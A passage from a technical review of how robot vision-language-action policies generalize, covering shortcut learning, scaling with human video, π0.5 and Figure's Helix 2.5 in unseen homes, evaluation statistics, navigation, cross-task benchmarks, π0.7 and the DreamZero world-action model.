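Their simulated experiments used LIBERO scenes in which each of two sub-datasets paired its own range of camera angles with its own object positions and instructions. At test time they swapped the pairings. Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset, or bringing the two ranges closer together, made all three policies they tested, including a pretrained π0, rely less on shortcuts. But adding camera angles hurt when the angle depended on the task. When they went from 2 angles to 10 and gave each task its own, the success rate of MiniVLA,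 a small VLA, fell to zero with swapped pairings.

For a physical test, they fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, filmed by a left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, filmed by a right camera. Both bags lay on the table every time. They then told the policy to move each bag while using the other bag's camera. People watched the videos and scored each rollout 1 if the policy clearly followed the shortcut, 0.5 if its behavior was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

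| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.60 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The result with the third object is the most informative, because the training data still contained neither of the tested pairings. Training on one object seen from both sides was apparently enough to stop π0 from using the camera as a cue for the others. The generated views add the tested pairings to the training data, so they repair the dataset but don't test generalization in the same way.

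The team also digitally swapped objects between scenes. They cut the target out of each image, filled in the background, pasted in a different object and added the original elsewhere as a distractor. This reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the physical robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in SimplerEnv, where the policy still followed the shortcut most of the time. The physical tests used only ten rollouts per condition, but they show that web pretraining and thousands of hours of robot data did not keep π0 from learning a shortcut present in 40 demonstrations.

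### Tens of thousands of hours of human video

People can film far more rooms than they can visit with a robot, so several groups in 2026 turned to egocentric video, recorded by a camera on a person's head. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) used 20,854 hours of it, covering 9,869 scenes and 43,237 objects. Software estimated the camera's motion and the position of 21 points on each hand. The team converted these estimates into wrist movements and joint angles for a 22-joint robot hand, so the video supplied actions as well as images.

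They pretrained the same VLA architecture on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, then fine-tuned each version on robot demonstrations of five tasks, such as sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score for task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The error in predicting hand movements in held-out human videos fell in a nearly perfect line against the logarithm of the hours:

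$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

The paper defines $D$ as hours, but the formula would then give a negative squared error beyond about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if $D$ is in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range.

The robot had demonstrations of all five tasks, usually 100 each, so the scores mostly show that human video makes fine-tuning more effective. A separate experiment comes closer to testing generalization. After further training on 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings in matching scenes, the policy learned to fold a shirt with 88% success from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Versions without the human video or without the matching recordings failed.

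Other groups report similar curves, mostly for prediction error:

- *HumanScale* (2026) reports that 100 to 5,000 hours of human video lowered action error after robot fine-tuning on both seen and unseen tasks. Its researchers attribute this to variety, because they had chosen each subset for broad coverage.
- *Motus2* (2026) extends the trend to stereo video, from 2,000 to 20,000 hours, but measures only how well the model predicts human actions.
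- In *HumanNet* (2026), a VLM trained on 1,000 hours of human video matched or slightly beat one trained on 100 hours of robot data, measured by error after robot fine-tuning.
- For recordings from robots themselves, Kadam and Parsa note that LingBot-VLA improved steadily between 3,000 and 20,000 hours.

Prediction error is a risky substitute for robot tests. In the bottle task of *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, the LoRA version had a lower action error than the fully fine-tuned one (0.0049 compared with 0.006) but scored much worse on the robot. Zheng and colleagues found that error and robot performance were correlated, but they tested only one architecture on five tasks.

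Robot tests in *LAPT-Scale* (2026) show a less regular pattern. The researchers kept the robot data fixed and varied the hours of human video and the type of training label. The labels were either estimated hand motion or *latent actions*, which are codes that a separate model infers from the video. That model was either the researchers' own or one called DreamDojo. The table shows average success in percent over three tasks with 20 rollouts each.

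| Labels for the human video | No video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand motion | 55.0 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 55.0 |
| Latent actions, DreamDojo | 55.0 | 61.7 | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Latent actions, their own model | 55.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 85.0 |

With hand-motion labels, the gain disappeared by 5,000 hours of video, mainly because success on a cup task fell from 100% to 40%. In EgoScale, by contrast, similar labels kept helping up to 20,000 hours. Some of this drop may be due to chance, since each task had 20 rollouts, but the value of extra video seems to depend on how researchers extract actions from it.

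*EgoStudy* (2026) finds that VLAs gain more from additional human video than world-action models do, though world-action models generally have lower error on robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) measures task success rather than prediction error, both in and out of distribution, and treats data variety and hours of data as separate sources of improvement.

### What a fixed backbone leaves open

The RT-1 ablation, the power laws, the shortcut experiments and EgoScale's comparison of hours of data all change the data for a given model. They show that variety helps that model, but not how much the gain depends on its pretrained weights. RT-2's comparison with RT-1 kept the robot data fixed and changed the backbone, and also found a large gain in unfamiliar conditions. The two results are compatible, but neither kind of experiment shows whether a better backbone reduces the need for varied data.

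Fitting a power law for each of several backbones would show how much robot data a stronger backbone can replace. In the mouse task, the fitted law gives a score of 0.8 at about 15 pairs. If a stronger backbone halved the coefficient $\beta$ and left the exponent $\alpha$ unchanged, about five pairs would be enough, and every other score would also take about a third as many pairs. If it changed $\alpha$ instead, the proportion of data saved would grow or shrink with the amount of data.

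The power laws come from single-task policies that never had to connect a word to an object, so language would need a separate test. Robot data and web data may contribute different abilities. According to Kadam and Parsa, in experiments with π0.5, data from other robots and environments mattered for unseen homes, while web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data.

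## Unseen homes and other real-world settings

An unfamiliar home combines most of the shifts described so far. Its counters are higher or lower, its dishes are in different places, and its drawers may have handles that appear in no demonstration. In the data-scaling experiments, recording in 32 rooms was enough for a policy that did one short task. Cleaning a kitchen takes many steps, and nobody can record every combination of kitchen, mess and order of steps.

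### One hundred training homes

Physical Intelligence built π0.5 for this problem. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 400 hours of recordings from the target robots and much more data from other sources. Those robots have a wheeled base, a torso that moves up and down, two arms and four cameras. The policy controls the base, torso and arms directly, 50 times per second, without a separate route planner or collision check.

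| Data source | What it contains | First training stage | Second training stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots in homes | household tasks in about 100 homes | yes | yes |
| Fixed arms in homes | one or two arms mounted on a surface, in a wider range of homes | yes | yes |
| Laboratory robots | many tasks on many robots, including Open X-Embodiment | yes | no |
| Subtask labels | text such as "pick up pillow", added by hand to robot recordings | yes | home recordings only |
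| Web data | captions, questions about images, locations of household objects | yes | yes |
| Verbal instructions | a person telling the robot, step by step, which subtask to do next | no | yes |

Training began from a VLM. In the first stage the model learned actions as FAST tokens, and in the second the team added an action expert trained with flow matching. Mobile robots doing household tasks supplied only 2.4% of the first-stage examples. The fixed arms are lighter and easier to carry, so the team could take them into more homes.

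Black and colleagues then took the robots to three real homes that were not in the training data and had them put items in a drawer, dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket. The robots attempted each task ten times in each home, and each attempt lasted roughly two to five minutes. The team reports that π0.5 succeeded consistently. The score was the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half of the dishes in the sink got about 50%. This measure is more lenient than the success rates used in most of the experiments above. Scores were similar in mock kitchens and bedrooms furnished for testing, so the team ran the remaining experiments there.

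Black and colleagues varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104. They first trained every version on robot data that excluded mobile robots, then on mobile-robot data from the chosen locations. They set the training length so that every version saw the same number of distinct examples, which separates the effect of variety from that of quantity. Scores generally rose with the number of locations.

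A control version trained with data from the test rooms themselves did about as well as the version trained with data from 104 other locations. This comparison is more informative about generalization than the scores are. It suggests that unfamiliar rooms barely hurt the 104-location policy's performance. Most of its remaining mistakes would probably have occurred even after training in those rooms.

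Without the other data sources, even a policy trained on data from the test rooms did much worse than the control. So did one trained only on the mobile-robot data from all 104 locations. The other sources apparently provided skills that a policy could not learn from 400 hours of data on the target robots.

### What each source contributed

Black and colleagues also left out one data source at a time. They scored each version on four household tasks in the mock rooms, with ten trials per task. In a second test, the robot picked named objects from a counter and put them in a drawer or sink. Some of these objects came from categories that the robot data does not contain.

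| Source left out | Household tasks | Named objects from unseen categories |
|---|---|---|
| Web data | no statistically significant change | significantly worse |
| Fixed arms in homes | significantly worse | significantly worse |
| Laboratory robots | significantly worse | significantly worse |
| Both kinds of other robot | worse still | significantly worse |

The table suggests that data from other robots helps with nearly everything the policy does, while web data helps mainly when an instruction names something that no robot has handled. In the second test, the policy chose the right object more often when it had trained in more homes, and it improved faster on new examples of familiar categories than on unfamiliar categories. Each home has its own household items, so adding homes also adds objects.

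The ablation measures the effect of training π0.5 on captions and questions from the web while it learns to act. It doesn't measure the value of the pretrained weights, because the version without web data still started from a VLM. RT-2's performance fell far more without its pretrained weights than without web data in its later training.

"No statistically significant change" is also consistent with a wide range of effects. Each version had 40 trials on the household tasks. If a version's true score were 50%, chance alone could move its measured score by up to about 15 points either way, and the difference between two versions by up to about 22. Partial credit narrows these ranges somewhat, but web data could still improve household task scores by several points without this experiment detecting it.

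### Choosing the next step

A command like "clean the bedroom" does not specify a movement. π0.5 first writes out a subtask $\hat\ell$, such as "pick up pillow", and then predicts the action chunk for it:

$$\pi_\theta(A_t, \hat\ell \mid o_t, \ell) = \pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t, \hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell \mid o_t, \ell)$$

The same network does both steps, unlike HAMSTER, where a separate controller follows the VLM's plan. The first factor contains only the subtask, not the original command $\ell$, so if the policy writes the wrong subtask, the action expert has no other information about what the person wanted.

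To test where good subtasks come from, Black and colleagues kept the part of π0.5 that produces movements and replaced the part that chooses the next step. GPT-4, given a task description and a list of common subtasks, did worst. A version without the verbal instructions was also much weaker, although these make up only about 11% of the mobile-robot examples for subtask prediction. Leaving out web data hurt performance too. This is hard to reconcile with the small effect of web data on the household tasks, unless chance hid a real loss there or the two sets of trials required different things.

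The second-best policy was trained on subtask labels but received the original command at run time and skipped the subtask step. Most of the benefit thus came from learning to predict subtasks, and much less from generating them during the task. π0.5 did better when it chose its own subtasks than when a human expert chose them, a condition the team had meant as an upper limit. The expert may have worded the subtasks differently from the training labels or switched between them at worse moments, but with so few trials the ranking may also be partly luck.

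Black and colleagues report that the policy still has trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, cabinets that are physically hard for the robot to open, and spills hidden by its arm. The policy sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. It also has little memory, which limits tasks that require remembering where something is or moving between rooms.

### Thirty homes without a vision-language model

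On 17 September 2026, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published results for Helix 2.5, a policy that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 Bay Area homes. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Helix 2.5 started from random weights rather than a VLM and was pretrained only on Index, Figure's own dataset of human behavior. Its predecessor, Helix 02, had started from a VLM and needed data from the places where the robot would work.

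Index consists of videos of everyday activities that people film with a phone app or wearable cameras. According to the company's figures, reported by Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, more than 86,000 people take part each week and add about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate the dataset would grow by about 50,000 hours a day, more than twice the total length of EgoScale's video.

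Figure fine-tuned a separate policy for each of the three tasks, using demonstrations from other places. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote on X that the company had rented the homes and that its robots worked there "without any new training", which is true of the homes but not of the tasks. The test shows whether a robot that has learned to make beds can make one in a stranger's house, not whether it can do a chore it has never learned.

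Within those limits the protocol was strict. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a summary for Korean PyTorch users, describes the main rules:

- Figure set aside the test toys, towels and bedding before the experiments. An AI model checked that none of them appeared in the task demonstrations, and people reviewed the result.
- Each task used the same weights in all 30 homes, and the test results played no part in choosing them.
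- People scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding afresh instead of recreating fixed starting positions.
- A trial counted only if the robot finished the whole task. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial failed.

There were also time limits, such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. To isolate the effect of Index, Figure trained a second set of policies with the same architecture, settings and task demonstrations, but from random weights. Infobae reports that the evaluations were blind. The table gives the counts that Park copied from Figure's chart. The last two columns are calculated from those counts, as explained below.

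| Task | From random weights | Pretrained on Index | Implied success per part, random weights | Implied success per part, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54% | 89% |
| Putting away 13–15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 81% | 94% |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 58% | 91% |
| All tasks | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | | |

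Figure's text gives the overall success without Index as 9%, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the contrast look larger than item-by-item scoring would. If a robot handles each of 14 toys successfully 94% of the time, and the toys are independent, it clears the room in about 40% of trials. At 81% per toy, it does so in 5%. The last two columns apply this reasoning to all three tasks, counting a bed as two pillows and two duvet corners. These estimates are only a guide because the toys are not independent, since a dark room or a deep rug makes all of them harder. By these estimates, pretraining cut the failures per toy to about a third, which is a large improvement and easier to interpret than an eightfold rise in finished rooms. The number of toys also explains why they were the hardest task, even though picking up one toy is probably easier than folding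 one towel.

π0.5 would presumably have scored lower under these rules, because its partial credit for half of the dishes would have become a failure. We can't compare the two systems, which differ in robot, tasks and homes as well as in scoring.

The experiment still helps show where generalization comes from. With the same task demonstrations, pretraining on people's behavior raised success in new homes from rare to frequent, without a web-trained VLM. However, the baseline is weak, as RT-2 with random weights was, because a network designed for pretraining had to learn from one task's demonstrations alone. Comparing against a version that started from a VLM, like Helix 02, would have shown whether Index replaces web pretraining or is only better than no pretraining. Testing the policy in the places where Figure recorded the task demonstrations would show how much of the 44% failure rate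 comes from the move to a new home, as the 104-location experiment did for π0.5.

These numbers are all company-reported, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not had independent peer review. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure does not consider general humanoid robotics solved. Figure's competitor 1X plans to deliver a home robot with only basic autonomy, whose owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

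### How many trials, and in how many places

A company that tests its own policy chooses the tasks, the rooms and the competing policies. Comparing success rates across papers is also unreliable because, as Xie and colleagues point out, real-world success depends on the task set, the robot, the cameras and the protocol. For their own check on physical robots, they therefore took every score from a single evaluation, published with MolmoB0T, a policy from the Allen Institute for AI. It tested five policies for 120 trials each on 40 tasks, in four environments at two institutions.

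Even 120 trials leave a wide margin. If a policy succeeds in half of them, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{120}} \approx 0.09$$

so its true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 41% to 59%. Two policies with 120 trials each have to differ by about 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Many of the comparisons in robot papers use 10 to 50 trials, and their margins are correspondingly wider.

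This formula assumes that the question is how the policy does in these particular environments. Someone who wants to know how it will do in a fifth environment has to allow for the differences between places too. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true success rate from one environment to another, $H$ the number of environments and $n$ the total number of trials, spread evenly. Then the squared standard error is approximately

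$$\frac{\sigma^2}{H} + \frac{p(1-p) - \sigma^2}{n}$$

The table shows the resulting margins for a 50% success rate, assuming for illustration that success rates vary between environments with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

| Trials | Environments | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4 | ±17 points |
| 1,200 | 4 | ±15 points |
| 120 | 30 | ±10 points |

Running ten times as many trials in the same four places hardly reduces the margin of error, while spreading the original 120 trials over 30 places nearly halves it. More training demonstrations in the same rooms also soon stop helping. By this standard, the 30 homes are the best feature of Figure's test. Under the same assumption, its 56% result has a margin of about 7 points, instead of the 5 that the simple formula gives. Testing π0.5 in three real homes can show that the policy works in homes it has not seen, but three homes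 are too few to estimate how often it would work in another.

RoboArena (2025) spreads testing across seven universities that all have the robot setup from DROID. Researchers there choose their own scenes and instructions, run two policies on the same task without knowing which is which, and record which one did better. More than 600 of these comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies. Developers can't tune a policy to these tests because the evaluators make them up on the spot. However, the ranking only compares the policies with each other, so even the best one may fail most of the time.

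A 2025 study by the Toyota Research Institute compared *large behavior models*, its term for diffusion policies that learn many tasks at once, with single-task policies in blind, randomized trials on physical robots and in simulation. Pretraining on many tasks made the policies more successful and more robust to changed conditions, and it reduced the amount of data needed for a new task. Performance also rose predictably with the amount and variety of pretraining data. The comparison varied the robot data, and its results agree with the ablations of π0.5, in which data from other robots accounted for most of the improvement.

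### Simulated results as forecasts of real ones

Simulation makes it easy to test in thousands of rooms, which shrinks both terms of the error formula. But running more simulated trials doesn't remove the error caused by inaccuracies in the simulator, such as slightly wrong friction or overly clean lighting.

REALM, a simulated benchmark from 2025, closely matches the camera images and control of a real arm. It covers 15 kinds of change and seven manipulation skills, with more than 3,500 objects. Its developers compared simulated results with physical ones and report a strong correlation. They also found that the policies they tested, π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5, were still far from robust.

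Such a correlation justifies using simulation to decide which policy to try first or which kind of change hurts performance most, but not treating a simulated success rate as a real one. If three policies score 20%, 40% and 60% in simulation and 10%, 20% and 30% on the robot, the correlation is perfect, but every simulated score is twice the real one. Black and colleagues' mock rooms avoid most of this problem because the robot, the contact forces and the cameras are real and only the home is staged.

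### Finding the way in unfamiliar buildings

Robots that mainly navigate have to handle new buildings but don't have to grasp objects. In vision-and-language navigation, an agent must use its camera to follow a route description, such as "walk past the sofa and stop at the second door on the left". Two common benchmarks, R2R and RxR, use scans of real buildings and reserve some of the buildings for testing. The RxR instructions are longer and come in several languages.

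The *Qwen-VLA* policy handles these routes with the same action expert that moves robot arms. For navigation, the expert predicts a series of waypoints, each a displacement along the floor and a change of heading, $(\Delta x, \Delta y, \Delta\theta)$. These three numbers fill the first channels of the output otherwise used for arm movement, and a mask removes the unused channels from the training loss. A line of text at the start of the input specifies the robot and what the numbers mean.

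The Qwen team reports 69.0% on R2R and 59.6% on RxR, using different metrics. The R2R figure is *oracle success*, which counts a route if the agent comes close enough to the goal at any point, even if it then continues past. The RxR figure counts only routes on which the agent stops close enough to the goal. Like the intention rate for robot arms, oracle success is lenient because it doesn't require the agent to complete the task.

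Memory matters more for these agents than for most robot arms. To follow an instruction about the second door on the left, an agent must know whether it has already passed the first. Kadam and Parsa describe most VLAs as acting only on the current observation, partly because long histories are slow to process and partly because a policy can learn to rely on cues in them that do not cause the correct action. Navigation models use history despite these problems, in different ways. NaVid uses the video so far as its context. StreamVLN combines a short window of recent frames with a pruned memory of the space that updates more slowly, and it reuses earlier computation to keep its delay bounded. VLingNav keeps written notes to avoid exploring the same place twice.

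Like RT-2 and π0.5, NaVid trains on web data, which it combines with navigation routes. Recognizing a sofa in a new building is similar to recognizing one in a photograph, so web pretraining is more directly useful for navigation than for folding a towel. NaVILA's results on a physical robot are consistent with this, since its VLM only had to choose short commands and a separately trained controller did the walking.

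Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) is a video game agent built on the company's Gemini model. It sees only the screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind reports that it can carry out instructions in games that were absent from its training, including the Viking survival game ASKA and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. An unfamiliar game is easier than an unfamiliar home because many games share the same keys for moving and turning, and a digital character picks up an object with a single command, which removes the hard part of manipulation. Gemini's training data also probably includes a lot of web text about Minecraft, so the game was hardly new to the underlying model, even though the agent had not trained by playing it.

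## Unseen tasks, recombined skills and video-pretrained policies

Figure's robots worked in homes that were new to them, but people had already demonstrated each chore elsewhere. A harder test is to give a robot a task that no one has demonstrated from start to finish, so it has to work out the movements from the instruction and the scene.

### Twenty-three tasks without demonstrations

*Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called AGNOSTOS. It runs in RLBench, a simulator with many tasks for a single robot arm. Policies train on 200 demonstrations of each of 18 standard tasks, then attempt each of 23 others 75 times. Thirteen of the new tasks (Level 1) share a kind of object or movement with the training tasks, such as cups or stacking. The other ten (Level 2) share neither.

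The table shows success rates in percent for some of the tested policies. PerAct was trained only on the 18 tasks. The R3M policy uses the encoder that Nair and colleagues trained on human video. X-ICM is the researchers' proposed remedy.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | All 23 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct | 19.0 | 7.6 | 14.0 |
| R3M | 12.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| π0 | 21.7 | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| X-ICM, 7B language model | 28.6 | 16.9 | 23.5 |
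| X-ICM, 72B language model | 37.6 | 20.3 | 30.1 |

OpenVLA averaged 13.6%, slightly less than PerAct, even though it was built on a VLM and pretrained on about a million robot episodes. PerAct's architecture suits RLBench, so the two aren't directly comparable, but pretraining did not help OpenVLA much on new tasks. "Unseen" here means absent from the 18 training tasks, so the earlier robot data used to train OpenVLA and π0 may have included similar tasks.

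One task, which involves a USB stick, inflates the Level 2 scores. π0 succeeded in 97% of rollouts on that task and in under 3% on average on the other nine. Most of the other policies also earned most of their Level 2 score on the USB task. Within Level 1, π0's success rate ranged from 85% on a task with a fridge to zero on tasks with a toilet seat and an umbrella.

X-ICM leaves out the policy network altogether and asks a language model to write the movement:

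1. Software turns each training demonstration into text. It lists the objects with their positions on a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, followed by the key moments of the movement, when the gripper opens or closes or the arm almost stops. Seven numbers describe each key moment: position, orientation and gripper state.
2. An image-generating model learns to predict a demonstration's last camera image from its first image and the instruction. Its internal features serve as a summary of what the task changes in the scene.
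3. For a new task, the method finds the 18 training demonstrations with the most similar features and puts their text into a prompt, followed by the new instruction and object positions.
4. The language model, Qwen2.5, continues the text with a list of key movements, which the arm carries out.

Choosing the examples by similarity matters less than having them. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the 72B version still reached 25.2%.

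The comparison with π0 favors X-ICM, because in simulation Zhou, Ye and colleagues gave their method the true positions of the objects, while π0 had to find them in camera images. A fairer comparison is with VoxPoser, an earlier method built on language models that also receives true positions. It averaged 15.6%, about eight points below the 7B version of X-ICM. So a language model that has seen no robot data beyond its prompt can recombine demonstrated movements to some extent, but 30% success is still low for a method that is given the objects' true positions.

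*Decompose and Recompose* (2026) tests its method for building new skills from existing ones on AGNOSTOS and on a physical arm. *Zero-WAM* (2026) attributes the VLAs' poor results partly to a mismatch between the features a VLM learns and the space of robot actions. It also incorrectly describes X-ICM as needing a robot trajectory from the unseen task, but all of X-ICM's examples come from the training tasks.

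### A longer prompt for the policy

A policy trained on much more varied robot data might do better. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes the VLA that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The model combines Gemma 3, a 4B VLM from Google, with an 860-million-parameter action expert and uses knowledge insulation. It differs from π0.5 mainly in how much information accompanies each training example.

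| Part of the prompt | Example | Source when the robot runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "clean the kitchen" | a person |
| Subtask | "open the fridge door" | a person or a separate high-level policy |
| Speed, quality and mistakes | quality 5 of 5, no mistakes | fixed settings |
| Control mode | joint angles or gripper position | fixed setting |
| Subgoal images | the scene as it should look a few seconds later | an image generator |

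Training randomly omits most of these parts, so the policy can later work with any subset. The labels for quality and mistakes let the researchers train on failed attempts and clumsy demonstrations without teaching the robot to imitate them, much as RECAP's labels do. In a laundry test, they trained on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the recordings. As they added worse recordings, performance kept improving with labels but could fall without them.

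The image generator starts from BAGEL, a 14B model pretrained on web images and video, and is trained to generate what each camera should show at the end of a subtask. It generates new images whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds. An image can specify how the gripper should hold a handle, which the instruction "open the fridge door" does not.

### Shirts on another robot

Most of Physical Intelligence's folding recordings came from small, light two-armed robots. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier, and for which they had no laundry data. The policy succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators steering the arms by remote control succeeded in 80.6%. The operators are a modest standard, because the UR5e is awkward to steer and they had never folded a shirt with those arms before, but the policy's result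 is still remarkable.

In the demonstrations on the small robots, people often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead gripped from straight above, which suits the longer arms better. Subgoal images improved the folding further.

π0.7 had already learned to fold shirts on one robot and to do other tasks with the UR5e, and in this test it combined the two. Other tests came closer to a new task. π0.7 could press the plunger of a coffee press, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe a pair of headphones and spin a desk fan, although Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data for any of these. It also reversed some familiar tasks, for example by putting dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. Its predecessors π0.5 and π0.6 struggled with such reversals. Policies tested in LIBERO-CF had similar trouble and kept doing the scene's usual task.

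### The air fryer

π0.7 could not do longer tasks from a single command. It failed when told only to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task that can take several minutes. It succeeded when a person talked it through the steps, such as grasping the handle with the left hand, opening the drawer and putting in the potato. π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly with the same kind of coaching.

Ai and colleagues then used the coaching sessions to train a high-level policy that gives π0.7 these short instructions. The robot loaded the air fryer without a person about as well as it had with live coaching, and nobody had to steer the arms at any point. The division of labor resembles π0.5's subtasks, with the person deciding the order of the steps and the policy producing the movements.

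The novelty of the task is disputed. In its release post, *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence wrote that the policy can perform tasks "never seen in its training data". According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the team found two episodes there in which a robot closes an air fryer, as well as related recordings in DROID. A video of the DROID recordings shows a Franka arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which The Decoder describes as structurally very close to loading a sweet potato.

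Physical Intelligence replies that the episodes are "quite different" from what its mobile robot did. It concedes that the dataset is so large that nobody can be certain which tasks are new. It also argues that recombining known pieces is what compositional generalization means, and that in practice it doesn't matter whether a skill comes from generalization or from a similar recording.

The last argument is reasonable if the goal is to operate an air fryer, but weaker if the goal is to predict what the robot will do with an appliance unlike any in the data. That prediction depends on how similar the nearest recording has to be. The DROID recording shows a different arm, a different room and a bottle, so transferring it to a mobile robot with a potato is real generalization. But coaching had already divided the task into opening, placing and closing, and the data contained a version of each.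 The experiment is therefore good evidence that π0.7 can transfer a step to another robot and object, but it gives little indication of whether the model can produce an unfamiliar movement.

Retraining π0.7 without the air fryer episodes would show how much they mattered. In a broader version of that test, Ai and colleagues removed either the 20% of their data with the greatest variety of tasks or, as a control, a random 20%. Removing the most varied data substantially reduced performance on the new short tasks, consistent with RT-1's finding that losing tasks harms performance more than losing recordings.

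### What things are and how they move

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) offers another response, which is that VLAs start from the wrong kind of pretraining. RT-2 could move a can of Coke to a picture of Taylor Swift because its VLM pretraining had taught it to recognize her and its robot data had taught it to move cans. A VLA told to untie a shoelace has no learned skill to connect the words to. It may have learned from still pictures and captions what a shoelace is and that it can be untied, but these don't show how the lace slides or where to pull. Video shows both through the changes from one frame to the next.

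Video has no motor commands either, so a policy built on it still needs robot data to link what it predicts to what the motors should do. Ye and colleagues split the problem in two. Let $I_{1:t}$ be the camera frames so far, $\ell$ the instruction and $q_t$ the state of the robot's body. The policy predicts the next $H$ frames and the actions $A_t$ that go with them:

$$\pi(I_{t+1:t+H}, A_t \mid I_{1:t}, \ell, q_t) = \pi(I_{t+1:t+H} \mid I_{1:t}, \ell, q_t)\;\pi(A_t \mid I_{1:t+H}, q_t)$$

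The first factor predicts what the task will look like as it succeeds. The second, *inverse dynamics*, infers the motor commands that would turn one frame into the next. The instruction appears only in the first factor, so in principle the robot can learn inverse dynamics from recordings of any task. A model that has learned from web video what untying a lace looks like could learn the motor commands for it from recordings of folding and stacking.

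### DreamZero step by step

The policy in that paper, DreamZero, trains one network for both factors. It starts from Wan2.1, a 14B model that turns an image and a text into a video, and adds small layers for reading the robot's state and for reading and writing actions. Training and running it work as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the camera frames, with all views joined into one picture, into a smaller representation $z$. One chunk covers 1.6 seconds of video and, on the main robot, the 48 actions of the same period.
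2. Training mixes the chunk's frames and actions with noise in the same proportion $\tau$. The network learns to predict the direction back to the clean frames and actions at once, given the real frames before them, written $c$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[w(\tau)\,\big\lVert v_\theta([z^\tau, A^\tau];\, c, \ell, q) - ([z, A] - [\epsilon_z, \epsilon_A]) \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

3. At run time, the network starts from noise and produces the next frames and actions together. The robot carries out the actions.
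4. The system then discards the predicted frames and puts the real camera images in their place before it predicts the next chunk.

This is the flow-matching loss of π0 with frames added, where $w(\tau)$ is a fixed weight. A video model that continues from its own output drifts further from reality with each chunk. The last step corrects this drift using the real observations the robot receives each time it acts. This removes errors in the generated video, but the robot can still move itself into unfamiliar situations. DreamZero's memory holds about six seconds of real video.

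The model's size makes it slow. In the first version, each 1.6-second chunk of movement took 5.7 seconds to compute. The researchers cut this to 0.15 seconds on two of NVIDIA's data-center GB200 systems, partly by reducing the denoising steps from 16 to one. Using a single step lowered progress on a table-clearing task from 83% to 52%, but a version trained to choose clean actions while the video is still noisy reached 74%. VLAs can run several more times per second than this, even on a consumer graphics card.

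Most of DreamZero's failures began with errors in its predicted video. The robot usually did what the predicted frames showed, even when they showed a mistake. An engineer can therefore watch the prediction to see what went wrong, which is harder with a VLA.

### DreamZero against two VLAs

Ye and colleagues recorded about 500 hours of data with the AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels, in 22 places such as homes, shops and cafés. They aimed for variety and seldom repeated a task. They trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 on the same recordings, with the same batch size and number of steps. One version of each started from its VLM alone, and another from its released weights, which had already been trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots.

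All tests took place in new surroundings with new objects. On the AgiBot, each policy attempted ten tasks that were in the training data and ten that were not, such as ironing, painting, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin, with eight rollouts per task. A separate set of policies trained on DROID attempted 20 tasks, twice each, whose verbs never occur in that dataset. The table shows average task progress in percent, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

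| Test | DreamZero | VLAs with earlier robot training | VLAs from a VLM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks | 62.2 | 27.4 | near 0 |
| AgiBot, unseen tasks | 39.5 | 16.3 | under 1 |
| Franka arm, unseen verbs | 49 | 31 and 33 | not tested |

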